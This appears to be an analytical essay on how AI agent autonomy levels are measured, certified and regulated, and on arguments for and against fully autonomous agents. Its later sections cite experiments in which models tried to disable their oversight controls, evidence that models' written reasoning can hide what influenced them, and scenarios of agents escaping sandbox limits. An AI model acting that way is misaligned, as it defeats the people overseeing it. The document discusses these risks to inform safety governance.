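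The easiest method is self-assessment. In the risk tool by Liu and colleagues, whoever fills in the form picks the Feng level that seems to fit the agent, and the form includes no check of the answer. Feng L5 puts an agent in the highest risk tier by itself, while Feng L3 or L4 only raises a borderline case from low to medium. The highest tier can bring expensive controls such as third-party validation, so a team has a reason to choose Feng L4 instead of L5.

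### Autonomy cases and certificates

Feng and colleagues propose an outside check. A third party would issue an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. It would apply only to one set of technical specifications (such as the model, prompts and tools) and one environment. Developers would store it with the agent's other data, where people and other agents could read it. The procedure has four steps:

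1. The developer gives the third party a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, which argues that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
2. The third party runs its own private tests to see whether the agent behaves as the case claims.
3. If it does, the third party issues a certificate for that level. If not, it asks for a new version of the agent, the case or both.
4. If the developer later changes the specifications or the environment, they have to apply again, although a minor change could get a quicker review.

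The autonomy case is modelled on the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Both contain objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope. For the online shop's refund agent, one objective might be never to pay more than 200 dollars without a clerk's approval. The evidence might include the payment tool's code and the results of several thousand test claims, some from dishonest customers. The scope would be this shop, with its current payment provider.

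Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency such as AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a private company could issue certificates. Their closest analogy is the security certificates that Cloudflare offers to websites. But a website qualifies by meeting basic configuration requirements, which are much easier to check than how an agent will behave with an unfamiliar user.

A certificate could help testers decide what to examine. At Feng L4 and L5, they might concentrate on the agent's long-term planning, and at Feng L2 and L3 on how it decides when to ask for feedback. Certificates could also help developers combine agents. In a team of only Feng L1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while a team of Feng L5 agents might communicate so little that people would find it hard to steer or debug.

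Renewal could be a heavy burden. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can change a database, creating new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. That seems a good reason for another review. But prompts are also part of the specifications, so a developer who edits the prompt every week would need 52 renewals a year. The scheme would work only if the quicker review took very little time.

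### An agent that needs one click

Feng and colleagues also want to improve the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. Some of these frameworks treat the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning revenue, as a threshold for higher risk. Suppose one agent can run a small online business alone, and another can do the same but stops once for its user's approval. In a test with no user present, only the first earns any money, so a company using such a framework might rate the second as safer. But a user can give that approval with a click, and Feng and colleagues argue that the two agents are about equally risky.

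This is convincing if the user wants the money and doesn't mind how the agent earns it. The click matters more if the user would notice and refuse a bad plan, such as cheating customers. Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so it would be unwise to count on users to do this. A buyer could infer from a Feng L4 certificate that a person gets a chance to say no, but not that the agent can do less harm than one at Feng L5.

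### Measuring the help an agent needs

To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*. The agent attempts a set of tasks while a standby user, who can be a person or another AI agent, gives it more help in each round. Suppose there are 100 tasks and the pass mark is 80%:

1. The agent works alone and completes 62 tasks. If it had completed 80, it would be at Feng L5.
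2. The user can now approve or reject what the agent proposes, as at Feng L4. The agent completes 74 tasks, which is still too few.
3. The user can also give advice and state preferences, as at Feng L3. The agent completes 85 tasks and passes.

The user records the help they gave. The evaluator then compares this record with the characteristics of the five levels and, in this case, places the agent at Feng L3. If the agent had failed again, the user would have shared the work in the next round and directed it in the last. To avoid running all five rounds, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there.

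The result depends heavily on the pass mark, which Feng and colleagues leave open. The same agent would be at Feng L4 with a pass mark of 70% and at L5 with a pass mark of 60%. A lower pass mark therefore makes an agent look more autonomous, although neither the agent nor its user has changed.

The score also depends on the standby user. On economics tasks, for example, an economist's advice might raise the score to 85% while a layperson's advice leaves it at 75%. In the approval round, a user who approves everything does not improve the score.

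### A better model gets a higher level

Now suppose the developer gives the agent a better model and changes nothing else. The agent still asks its user for advice as often as its developer designed it to, but continues with its best guess if nobody answers. It scores 83% alone, so it passes in the first round and moves from Feng L3 to Feng L5, even though a Feng L5 agent is supposed to have no way to involve its user.

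The assisted evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to cap what the agent may do without help. The two can also differ in the opposite direction. A bad agent that cannot accept help would fail every round, even though it exactly fits the definition of Feng L5.

(The 83% is also less decisive than it looks. With only 100 tasks, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 90%, so a second run might put it back below the pass mark.)

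A new model invalidates the old certificate, as Feng and colleagues could point out, so nobody could run the upgraded agent without another review. This would stop certificates from going out of date, but the reviewer would still need a way to choose the level for the new certificate.

A better reply is that the evaluation determines the highest level at which the agent works well enough, and the developer can then apply for any level up to that one. Feng and colleagues introduce the evaluation partly to help a developer decide which level to build a case around. On this reading, the upgraded agent could work at Feng L5, but its developer could still get a Feng L3 certificate by showing that the agent consults its user.

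However, they also present the evaluation as a way for a third party to verify a level that a developer claims, and this reply doesn't justify that use. The third party would need another test, in which the agent gets tasks it could easily finish alone and the tester checks whether it still stops to ask.

Such a test would need a lot of trials. If an agent never skips a required approval in *n* independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of skipping is below about 3/*n*. With 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and even those would show little about situations the tester hadn't thought of.

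Feng and colleagues report no trial of certificates, autonomy cases or assisted evaluations, so all three are still only proposals.

### Reading the code

If software blocks an action until somebody approves it, a reviewer can learn more from the code than from thousands of trials. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried code inspection on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how easily people can see what it is doing.

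Some scores come almost directly from a line of code. AutoGen's `human_input_mode` setting can be `ALWAYS`, `TERMINATE` or `NEVER`. With `ALWAYS`, an agent seeks human input after every step, and with `NEVER`, it runs without waiting for human input once it has started. The researchers found that seven of the ten applications never consulted their users and eight could run arbitrary code.

Separate scores also show differences that a single level would hide. GPT-Academic always consults its user, but it can run any code, with access to the internet and the computer it runs on. AutoTx never consults its user, but it has only preconfigured tools and runs in a container that keeps it from directly changing the computer.

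The three researchers agreed fairly well, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can write their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness for risk assessment, because reviewers need to know what an agent can do to judge how much harm it could cause.

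Even the setting for human input can be misleading. An agent set to `ALWAYS` may continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply, so its user has something closer to a limited time to veto each step than a requirement to approve it. An application may also have one agent that talks to the user and others that never do. Cihon and colleagues describe both Dream Team and GraphRAG this way, but they score Dream Team as never consulting its user and GraphRAG as always doing so.

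Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that the scores are correct. Cihon and colleagues left it to later work to compare the scores with how the agents behave when they run. Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a useful preliminary check, but say it can't capture how an agent and its user interact.

Still, code inspection could fill part of the gap in the certificate scheme. Switching an agent to a better model leaves its approval settings unchanged, so the switch wouldn't raise its score for human involvement. A reviewer could confirm from the code that large refunds need a clerk's approval, then run live tests on whatever depends on the agent's judgement. The developer would have to share the code, which may be easier to arrange with a certifier than with the public.

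### Permission from the organisation responsible

*Separating Capability from Permission*, by a team at ExxonMobil, describes a framework in which reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which sets an upper bound on its permission level. They then choose a level at or below this bound where the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the company should redesign the application before using it.

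Reviewers have to assess the whole system rather than its parts. In the company's system for repairing drilling data, each sub-agent can do only a limited task, such as finding gaps or reading logs. Together, they can respond to the request "find and fix data gaps" by detecting a gap, working out its cause and starting a repair. A reviewer who assessed the sub-agents one at a time would underestimate what the system can do.

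The team also describes a system for oil-field engineers, who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. The system could carry out some tasks itself, but the company allows it only to give advice. Interpreting its findings takes engineering judgement, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well.

Both systems are in use, and the team says they show that the framework manages risk effectively. The evidence doesn't fully support that claim, because the team doesn't report how many failures the chosen levels prevented or whether different reviewers would have picked the same levels. It leaves a fuller evaluation to future work.

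The company is also judging its own agents. It has to answer for their failures, which gives it good reason to be careful, but it benefits from the labour they save. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the level if a third party had checked it.

### Autonomy earned skill by skill

A level can also depend on an agent's record. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that an agent earn autonomy separately for each skill. The agent first observes people, then produces drafts in a sandbox, proposes outputs for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The refund agent might reach the final stage for late parcels while still needing approval for damaged goods.

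Once the agent is producing drafts, promotion depends on its correction rate, which is the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. The rate must be below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must also pass that test. A person must then authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate gets too high or it meets too many unfamiliar cases.

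Suppose the threshold for promotion is 5%, and the clerk corrects 12 of the agent's first 100 late-parcel refunds, then 9, 6 and 4 in the next three batches of 100. The owner can now let the agent handle these refunds alone. If the threshold for demotion is 10% and corrections rise to 15% during a postal strike, the agent automatically goes back to asking for approval. Only promotion needs the owner's decision, because an undeserved promotion costs the shop money, while an unnecessary demotion just takes some of the clerk's time.

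The main weakness is that a careless reviewer can also produce a low correction rate. Suppose 20% of the refunds are wrong, but the clerk catches only 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did. The clerk then corrects 0.20 × 0.136 = 2.7% of the refunds, well below the threshold. A clerk who becomes less attentive every week will even produce the falling correction rate that the rule requires. Weber and Taneja recognise this problem and recommend occasionally planting errors to check that reviewers are still attentive.

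People also review less of the agent's work once it acts alone. Nobody will correct a refund they haven't looked at, so automatic demotion would work only if the shop kept checking a sample of refunds.

Taken literally, the rule would also never promote a perfect agent, because a correction rate of 0% can't fall. This flaw would be easy to fix, but a real trial would probably have revealed it. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot to test whether their system could restore the quality of a model's answers after the topic changed, but it didn't promote or demote any agents. The average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, then returned to 0.957 when the system switched to another method of producing answers. Another AI model scored the answers to only 40 prompts, and Weber and Taneja give no margin of error.

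The four methods respond differently to the upgrade that raised the agent's score from 62% to 83%:

| Method | Who sets the level | Effect of the better model | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted evaluation (Feng and colleagues) | A third party, for a certificate | Feng L3 becomes Feng L5 | Proposed only |
| Code inspection (Cihon and colleagues) | Whoever reviews the code | None, if the code stays the same | Tested for agreement between reviewers, but not against agents' behaviour |
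| Permission levels (*Separating Capability from Permission*) | The organisation that answers for the agent | The upper bound may rise, but the permission stays the same until the organisation raises it | In use for two systems, without data on outcomes |
| Earned autonomy (Weber and Taneja) | A person, once the agent's record is good enough | No promotion until corrections fall and a person agrees | Rules for promotion and demotion proposed only |

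### What the rules require

European Union law requires human oversight of some AI systems without giving them autonomy levels. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act divides uses of AI into four levels of risk, from unacceptable uses, which are banned, to uses with minimal or no risk. Sorting job applications is a high-risk use, so the oversight requirement would normally cover an agent that does it, even if the agent asked a recruiter before every rejection. The requirement probably wouldn't cover the refund agent, even if it ran on its own.

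For high-risk systems, the oversight rules are in Article 14. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
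- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

These rules don't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, which legally requires checkpoint approval. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

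It is less clear whether a high-risk agent could run at Feng L5. Its off-switch might satisfy the last item on the list if the agent stops in a safe state. An agent that ranks job applicants might satisfy the other items too, because a recruiter can ignore the ranking. An agent that sends rejection letters by itself would be less likely to satisfy them, particularly if nobody could reverse its decisions. Article 14 makes the level of autonomy legally relevant but doesn't include a method for measuring it. The Commission's guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements could provide one.

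None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set two start dates for Article 14:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Removing an approval step from an existing agent might therefore bring the agent under the rules, if regulators consider that a significant change.

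Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026. Weber and Taneja cite it as an example of a high-level governance framework, in contrast to their own detailed rules for moving an agent up or down a level.

The AI Act doesn't use numbered autonomy levels for agents. The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems. The codes don't distinguish a Feng L2 agent from an L5 one. Still, they mean the EU is preparing to authorise outside organisations to assess agents, and Feng and colleagues' certificates would also need outside assessors.

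Outside the law on high-risk systems, some researchers want to use levels to decide who pays for harm. *Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability separate from Feng and colleagues' essay, proposes a preliminary scale for agents and uses the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a case study. The proposal is meant to inform future policy and does not bind courts. If courts did use such a scale, developers and users would have a financial reason to dispute an agent's level, and a level the developer had picked on a form would be hard to defend.

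## Whether fully autonomous agents should be built

Two position papers from 2025 argue that developers should not build fully autonomous AI, but they address different systems. Mitchell and colleagues oppose agents that can write and run their own code without fixed constraints. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, oppose AI that sets its own goals without responsible human oversight. Neither position rules out every agent at Feng L5, where the user can only read logs and use an off-switch.

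### Three meanings of full autonomy

An agent can be fully autonomous in one of these senses and not in the others:

| Agent | No user involvement (Feng L5) | Code beyond fixed constraints (Mitchell and colleagues) | Self-chosen goals without responsible oversight (Adewumi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund agent that runs alone in a simulation with pretend money | Yes | No | No |
| A coding agent that runs alone in a sealed sandbox | Yes | No by their definition, yes by their table | No |
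| A coding agent with free run of a real computer, which consults its user | No | Yes | No |
| A research agent that picks its own projects and answers to nobody, but can't write code | Yes | No | Yes |

Mitchell and colleagues' position on the second row is unclear, because their definition includes the words "beyond predefined constraints" but their table of levels and their discussion of security leave them out. On the narrow reading, which keeps those words, they have no objection to a coding agent that can't reach anything outside its sandbox, but on the broad reading they oppose it, along with most of the coding agents that people already use.

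The narrow reading fits their reasoning better. They object to complete freedom to create and run code because an agent with that freedom could override human control. If the agent can't escape its sandbox, its owner can still delete the entire sandbox, even after the agent has rewritten everything inside it.

Adewumi and colleagues base their definition of full autonomy on a three-level model by Zeigler (1990). A level 1 system achieves objectives that somebody set for it, a level 2 system can also adapt to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They call a level 3 system fully autonomous only if it has no responsible human oversight.

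This is close to what philosophers mean by autonomy. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, points out that engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it chooses its own manoeuvres, although somebody else gave it the goal of driving safely and efficiently to a destination. Philosophers since Kant have usually reserved the word for those who decide on their own goals or principles, which the car does not do.

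Adewumi and colleagues do not say exactly what responsible oversight requires. They leave developers and others to decide for each use, which is reasonable because the systems differ so much, but it makes their position hard to apply. A developer could claim that an employee who reads the logs once a month is overseeing the agent, and nothing in the paper clearly contradicts that claim.

### Does risk rise as people give up control?

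The argument of Mitchell and colleagues has three premises:

1. The more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. Full autonomy has no clear benefit of its own.
3. Agents over which people keep some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

To support the first premise, they collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They grouped these under 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency, and judged how the benefits and risks for each value change as autonomy increases.

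For nine values, they conclude that risk increases with autonomy: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. The other five cut both ways:

- *Assistiveness*: a more autonomous agent can do more for its user, but may also replace workers.
- *Efficiency*: an accurate agent saves more time, while an inaccurate one leaves a longer trail of mistakes to find and fix.
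- *Equity*: an agent might help to make a workplace fairer, but greater autonomy makes it more like an artificial worker and so a threat to jobs.
- *Relevance*: an agent with more freedom can find more useful material, but personalisation can reinforce a user's prejudices.
- *Sustainability*: an agent might find new solutions to environmental problems, but the models use a lot of energy and water.

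The case is most convincing for accuracy, because errors accumulate when nobody corrects them. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. It will complete a 50-step job correctly about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If a user checks the work after steps 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fixes every mistake, only a mistake in the last ten steps can spoil the result, and the success rate rises to about 90% (0.99¹⁰). The improvement would be smaller if the user missed some mistakes.

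Other judgements have weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues mark humanlikeness as a risk that increases with autonomy, but they explain that it is present at every level, even in a chatbot that only prints text. They also write in an appendix that a fully autonomous agent acts on fictional scenarios with no possibility of verification or correction. This is too strong, because someone can check a finished report or program even if nobody watched the agent produce it.

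Some of the risks depend more on access than on autonomy. One of their examples is an agent that could drain the bank account it uses for shopping. An agent with much less autonomy could do the same if its user approved payments carelessly.

The review is qualitative, so it can't show how fast risk increases or whether the benefits increase faster. Counting nine values against five wouldn't answer the question either, because a small loss of consistency is not as bad as a death. Mitchell and colleagues recognise this when they identify safety as the most serious concern.

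More direct evidence came in 2026, when Shapira and colleagues documented ten substantial vulnerabilities during their two-week test of lightly restricted agents. The test shows that such agents can be dangerous, but it had no comparison group of similar agents under closer supervision, so it doesn't measure how much of the danger came from autonomy.

Even if risk does rise at every level, a steady rise would be as good a reason to rule out the level below full autonomy as to rule out full autonomy itself. Mitchell and colleagues need a reason specific to the top level, and their discussion of security provides one. At the lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code may find a route they didn't think to block. If it can also remove the constraints on its code, no other safeguard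 in the software is dependable. This is a good argument against full autonomy in the narrow sense, but not against an agent that runs without a user inside limits it can't change.

### What full autonomy could offer

The second premise, that full autonomy has no clear benefit, seems to conflict with the review. Mitchell and colleagues write that a fully autonomous agent offers complete automation of complex processes. The premise is easier to defend if it means that a less autonomous agent could provide nearly all the same benefits.

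Mitchell and colleagues also doubt on philosophical grounds that autonomy is good in itself. Philosophers usually explain a person's agency through beliefs, desires and reasons for acting. Current AI systems aren't known to have such mental states, so Mitchell and colleagues see no value in an agent's freedom that would offset the risks to people.

Feng and colleagues doubt that fully autonomous agents (Feng L5) are usually worth the risk, but they describe two exceptions. One is an agent in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The other is work so complicated that users make the result worse when they try to help.

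Suppose an agent analyses 100 sets of measurements and gets 95 right. Its user doesn't understand the method, overrules ten of the correct analyses because they look odd, and fixes one of the five wrong ones. The number of correct results falls from 95 to 86, so in this case the user should accept the agent's analyses without changing them.

It is hard to find out whether a user's involvement helps when nobody understands the work well enough to tell from reading it whether the agent or the user was right. The developer would need tasks whose answers become known later, such as weather forecasts, and could then compare the agent's record with and without the user. The comparison should also account for how serious each mistake is, because a user who spoils ten unimportant results but prevents one disaster may still be worth having.

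Dangerous work is a weaker case for full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues mention robots that defuse bombs and remove poisons. These robots keep people out of danger, but a person can often direct them from a safe distance. Full autonomy helps only when the connection is too slow or unreliable for remote control, as it would be for a spacecraft that has to avoid a rock before a signal can reach Earth.

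All these examples support agents that work without user involvement, but none requires an agent that can escape its operating limits or choose its own goals. The spacecraft, for example, can decide on its own how to avoid the rock on the way to a destination its builders chose.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss a more ambitious argument for full autonomy, that artificial general intelligence could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Some people expect such a system to be fully autonomous. On that view, refusing to build fully autonomous agents would mean giving up general intelligence too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone develops general intelligence, people should still keep some control over it.

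Totschnig argues that an AI that chooses its own goals may be possible, not that anyone should build one. He thinks a general AI might change its final goal as its understanding of the world and of itself develops. Most writers on the long-term risks of AI have thought that an AI has no reason to change its final goal, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve the original one. An AI whose final goal was to cure malaria, for instance, would expect to save fewer people if it took up chess instead. Totschnig thinks this view relies on questionable assumptions about goals and values. If he is right, a developer could unintentionally build the kind of AI that Adewumi and colleagues oppose.

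### The pressure of competition

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that people will adopt agents that act by themselves whether or not that is wise. A "tool AI" only gives information or advice, and people decide what to do with it. Gwern expects companies that use tool AIs to lose out to companies that use agents, because customers usually want the action itself. For example, someone who asks for directions would rather get to their destination without having to drive.

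Part of the argument is about speed. Suppose people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and better software makes the rest of the job *s* times faster. The whole job then becomes

1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* is, this can never exceed 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, so no improvement in the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. A rival without the person has no such limit.

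People can also become the weaker part of a team. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a computer, the players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. According to Gwern, human mistakes decided more and more games from about 2007, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing opening moves before the game. Gwern also doubts that airline pilots who oversee an autopilot make flights safer overall, since human error causes most accidents. That inference is less convincing, because accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

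The speed calculation is a better argument against per-step approval than against all human involvement. Suppose a refund agent takes two minutes to prepare each refund and a clerk takes two minutes to approve it. A faster agent can at most double the speed of the whole process. If the clerk approves only one refund in 100, the average human time falls to 1.2 seconds per refund, and a faster agent can speed up the process by a factor of up to about 101 (ignoring time spent waiting for the clerk). A competitor that removed the clerk would gain very little until its agent was extremely fast.

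Trading is one of the exceptions, because a person can't approve even a small share of trades that happen in milliseconds. But leaving people out is risky. When something went wrong at Knight Capital, a trading firm Gwern himself uses as an example, it was hard for anyone to find the problem and intervene before the losses mounted. A trading program can have a hard limit on its total losses even if no person approves each order.

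Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because an AI learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so, given enough training data, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This seems plausible, but a developer can let an AI choose its training examples and still limit how it acts in the world.

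Competition shows at most that companies will be tempted to build fully autonomous agents, not that they should. But it matters to anyone who wants to prevent such agents from being built. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. A company that keeps people involved may just lose customers to competitors that don't. Companies would be most likely to break a voluntary ban where full autonomy was most profitable, so a ban would probably have to cover the whole industry.

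### Human control and the nuclear false alarms

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their third premise, that keeping human control reduces risk, with a Cold War false alarm. They write that in 1980 computers wrongly showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared different warning systems and found that there was no attack.

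The cited source, UPI (2019), is mainly about a different alarm. It dates the report of more than 2,000 missiles to 9 November 1979 and treats the alarms of 1980 as later events. However, the other details fit 1980 better. In June 1980, the Strategic Air Command ordered American bomber crews to start their engines, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In the 1979 alarm, ten fighters took off, along with the aircraft from which the president could direct a nuclear war.

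The number of missiles doesn't establish whether the alarm happened in 1979 or 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that one display showed 2,020 missiles on 3 June 1980. The Arms Control Association dates a famous telephone call about 2,200 missiles to that night, while the National Security Archive dates it to 1979. The 1979 date seems more likely because the Arms Control Association attributes the call to software that simulated an attack, which caused the 1979 alarm. Mitchell and colleagues may have the right year but the wrong source, or they may have combined two alarms.

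Human control had mixed results on 3 June 1980. At 2:25 a.m., a display at SAC showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. According to a Senate report, SAC staff telephoned the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analysed data from all the warning sensors, and were told that NORAD had no sign of a launch. About two minutes after the first warning, an officer ordered the bomber crews to start their engines anyway. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Investigators blamed a computer chip worth less than 50 cents, which put the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros.

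Three days later, NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault when the false numbers reappeared. SAC again ordered the crews to start their engines, then kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the officers' conference call ended. The reconstruction concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything".

That conclusion goes a little too far, because people recognised both alarms as false and nobody launched a missile. But they had two advantages that the user of an AI agent may not have. Satellites and radars gave them evidence that didn't depend on the faulty messages, and starting an engine is easy to reverse, so a hasty first response did little damage. An office worker who sees only the agent's own summary and has a few seconds to approve a payment has neither advantage.

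Harold Brown, the defense secretary, assured President Carter that human safeguards left no chance of an irreversible mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted this, arguing that if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse. No recorded false alarm has ended in nuclear war, but a few fortunate outcomes can't show that the safeguards were as reliable as Brown claimed.

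The 1980 case also has little to do with autonomous machines. The computers displayed a false number, and people decided how to respond. According to UPI, the system in 1979 could order some preparations for war by itself, which is closer to the danger that concerns Mitchell and colleagues.

A better example for that purpose is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In 1983, a satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov judged the report false, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved hundreds. He used general knowledge about war that wasn't built into the warning system.

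Mitchell and colleagues write that the advantage of semi-autonomous systems depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the task and the nature of the human involvement. With those conditions, the third premise is reasonable. Keeping a person involved gives much less protection than it appears to when that person approves most of the dangerous commands they see, as Anthropic's testers did.

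### Goals that nobody chose

Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments against full autonomy. Some apply to AI generally, such as those about job losses and bias learned from training data. The strongest arguments are about AI systems that work against the people overseeing them.

Opponents of full autonomy cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024) in which leading models that were strongly pushed to pursue a goal tried to disable their oversight controls. They also cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced its answer. An AI that can change its goals might therefore adopt a harmful one and interfere with its controls without its logs showing either.

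This is a serious problem for Feng L5, because the user relies on activity logs to decide whether to use the off-switch. It is also a problem for Adewumi and colleagues, who recommend human oversight, because an AI that can mislead the reader of a log can mislead a human overseer. Their argument therefore supports limits that the AI can't change at least as strongly as it supports more human oversight.

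The experiments with strongly prompted models also don't show how often an AI would behave this way in ordinary use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's count of AI incidents in news reports, also cited as evidence, doesn't show this either. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose sharply from February 2023 to more than 600. The rise began soon after ChatGPT came out, when many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it. The count also doesn't separate autonomous systems from others.

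Adewumi and colleagues also answer six objections to their position. These are the main ones:

- *People slow down progress.* They reply that removing people would leave them without a meaningful contribution and reduce their own autonomy. This is a reason to value human involvement even if it prevents no accidents, but it has to compete with whatever the faster system would provide, such as new medicines.
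- *Developers can make AI friendly.* They reply that developers already try, and that the training methods have side effects. In one study they cite, training a model to be more helpful partly conflicted with training it to be harmless.
- *Companies have safety procedures.* They welcome these but point out that misbehaviour continues in spite of them.
- *A truly autonomous AI would be ethical.* This objection comes from Kant's idea that acting autonomously means acting on universal moral principles. They reply that people are autonomous and often behave badly.
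- *AI can't choose its own goals.* They reply, following Totschnig, that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a mark of intelligence.

The reply about Kant doesn't answer the objection, because a Kantian can say that people who behave badly aren't acting autonomously in Kant's sense. But the objection is of little use to a developer, because nobody has a test that shows whether an AI acts on universal moral principles or only appears to.

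Adewumi and colleagues reject any date after which full autonomy would become acceptable, because they say some of their arguments will always apply. This is true of their concern that people would lose control over their own lives, but less clearly true of their concern about hidden reasoning, which better methods of inspecting models might one day reveal. Someone persuaded mainly by the concern about hidden reasoning could reasonably oppose full autonomy now and accept it later if such methods are developed.

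### AI that doesn't act

Another proposal is to build very capable AI that isn't an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One of its two main parts would develop theories that could explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities rather than a single confident answer.

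People could use such a system to help with scientific research, deciding for themselves what to do with every answer. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. Other software would block the action if that probability was above a threshold. An agent with this guardrail might run without user involvement, and people would be responsible mainly for setting the threshold.

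An earlier form of the proposal is Holden Karnofsky's idea of tool AI, which Gwern's essay argues against. Karnofsky modeled the idea on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best serve some purpose. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action.

Gwern objects that people stop checking a tool once they trust it, so their involvement adds delay but not much judgement. For example, drivers who follow every instruction from a navigation app carry out its plan almost as directly as a machine would, and enough of them can change the traffic on which the app bases its advice.

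*Tools want to become agents* describes a different problem. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal, that plan may be to turn the AI into an agent and let it do the job, because the AI may be cleverer and faster than any other resource its owner has.

A Scientist AI is partly protected from this problem because its purpose is to give accurate probabilities rather than the most effective plan. But its owner could make it part of an agent with a short, ordinary program that repeatedly asks it which of twenty actions is most likely to succeed and then carries out that action. Whether the AI stays non-agentic therefore depends on who has access to it and what they connect it to, as well as on how its developers trained it.

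### Automated research and a slower frontier

By September 2026, AI companies were discussing full automation of their own research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

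The intern isn't fully autonomous in any of the three senses if people direct its work and enforce its limits. Help Net Security reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The automated researcher is harder to classify because its name describes what it can do, not who supervises it. It could run whole projects without a user and still work on questions that people choose. If it also chose the questions, it would be at Zeigler's level 3. Whether Adewumi and colleagues would then call it fully autonomous would depend on the oversight.

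Research is also where the pressure to remove people could become particularly strong. If a company's agents can run an experiment in an hour but wait a day for someone to choose the next one, the wait takes up 24 of every 25 hours. Making the experiment instant would speed up the cycle by only about 4%, whereas removing the wait would make it 25 times faster.

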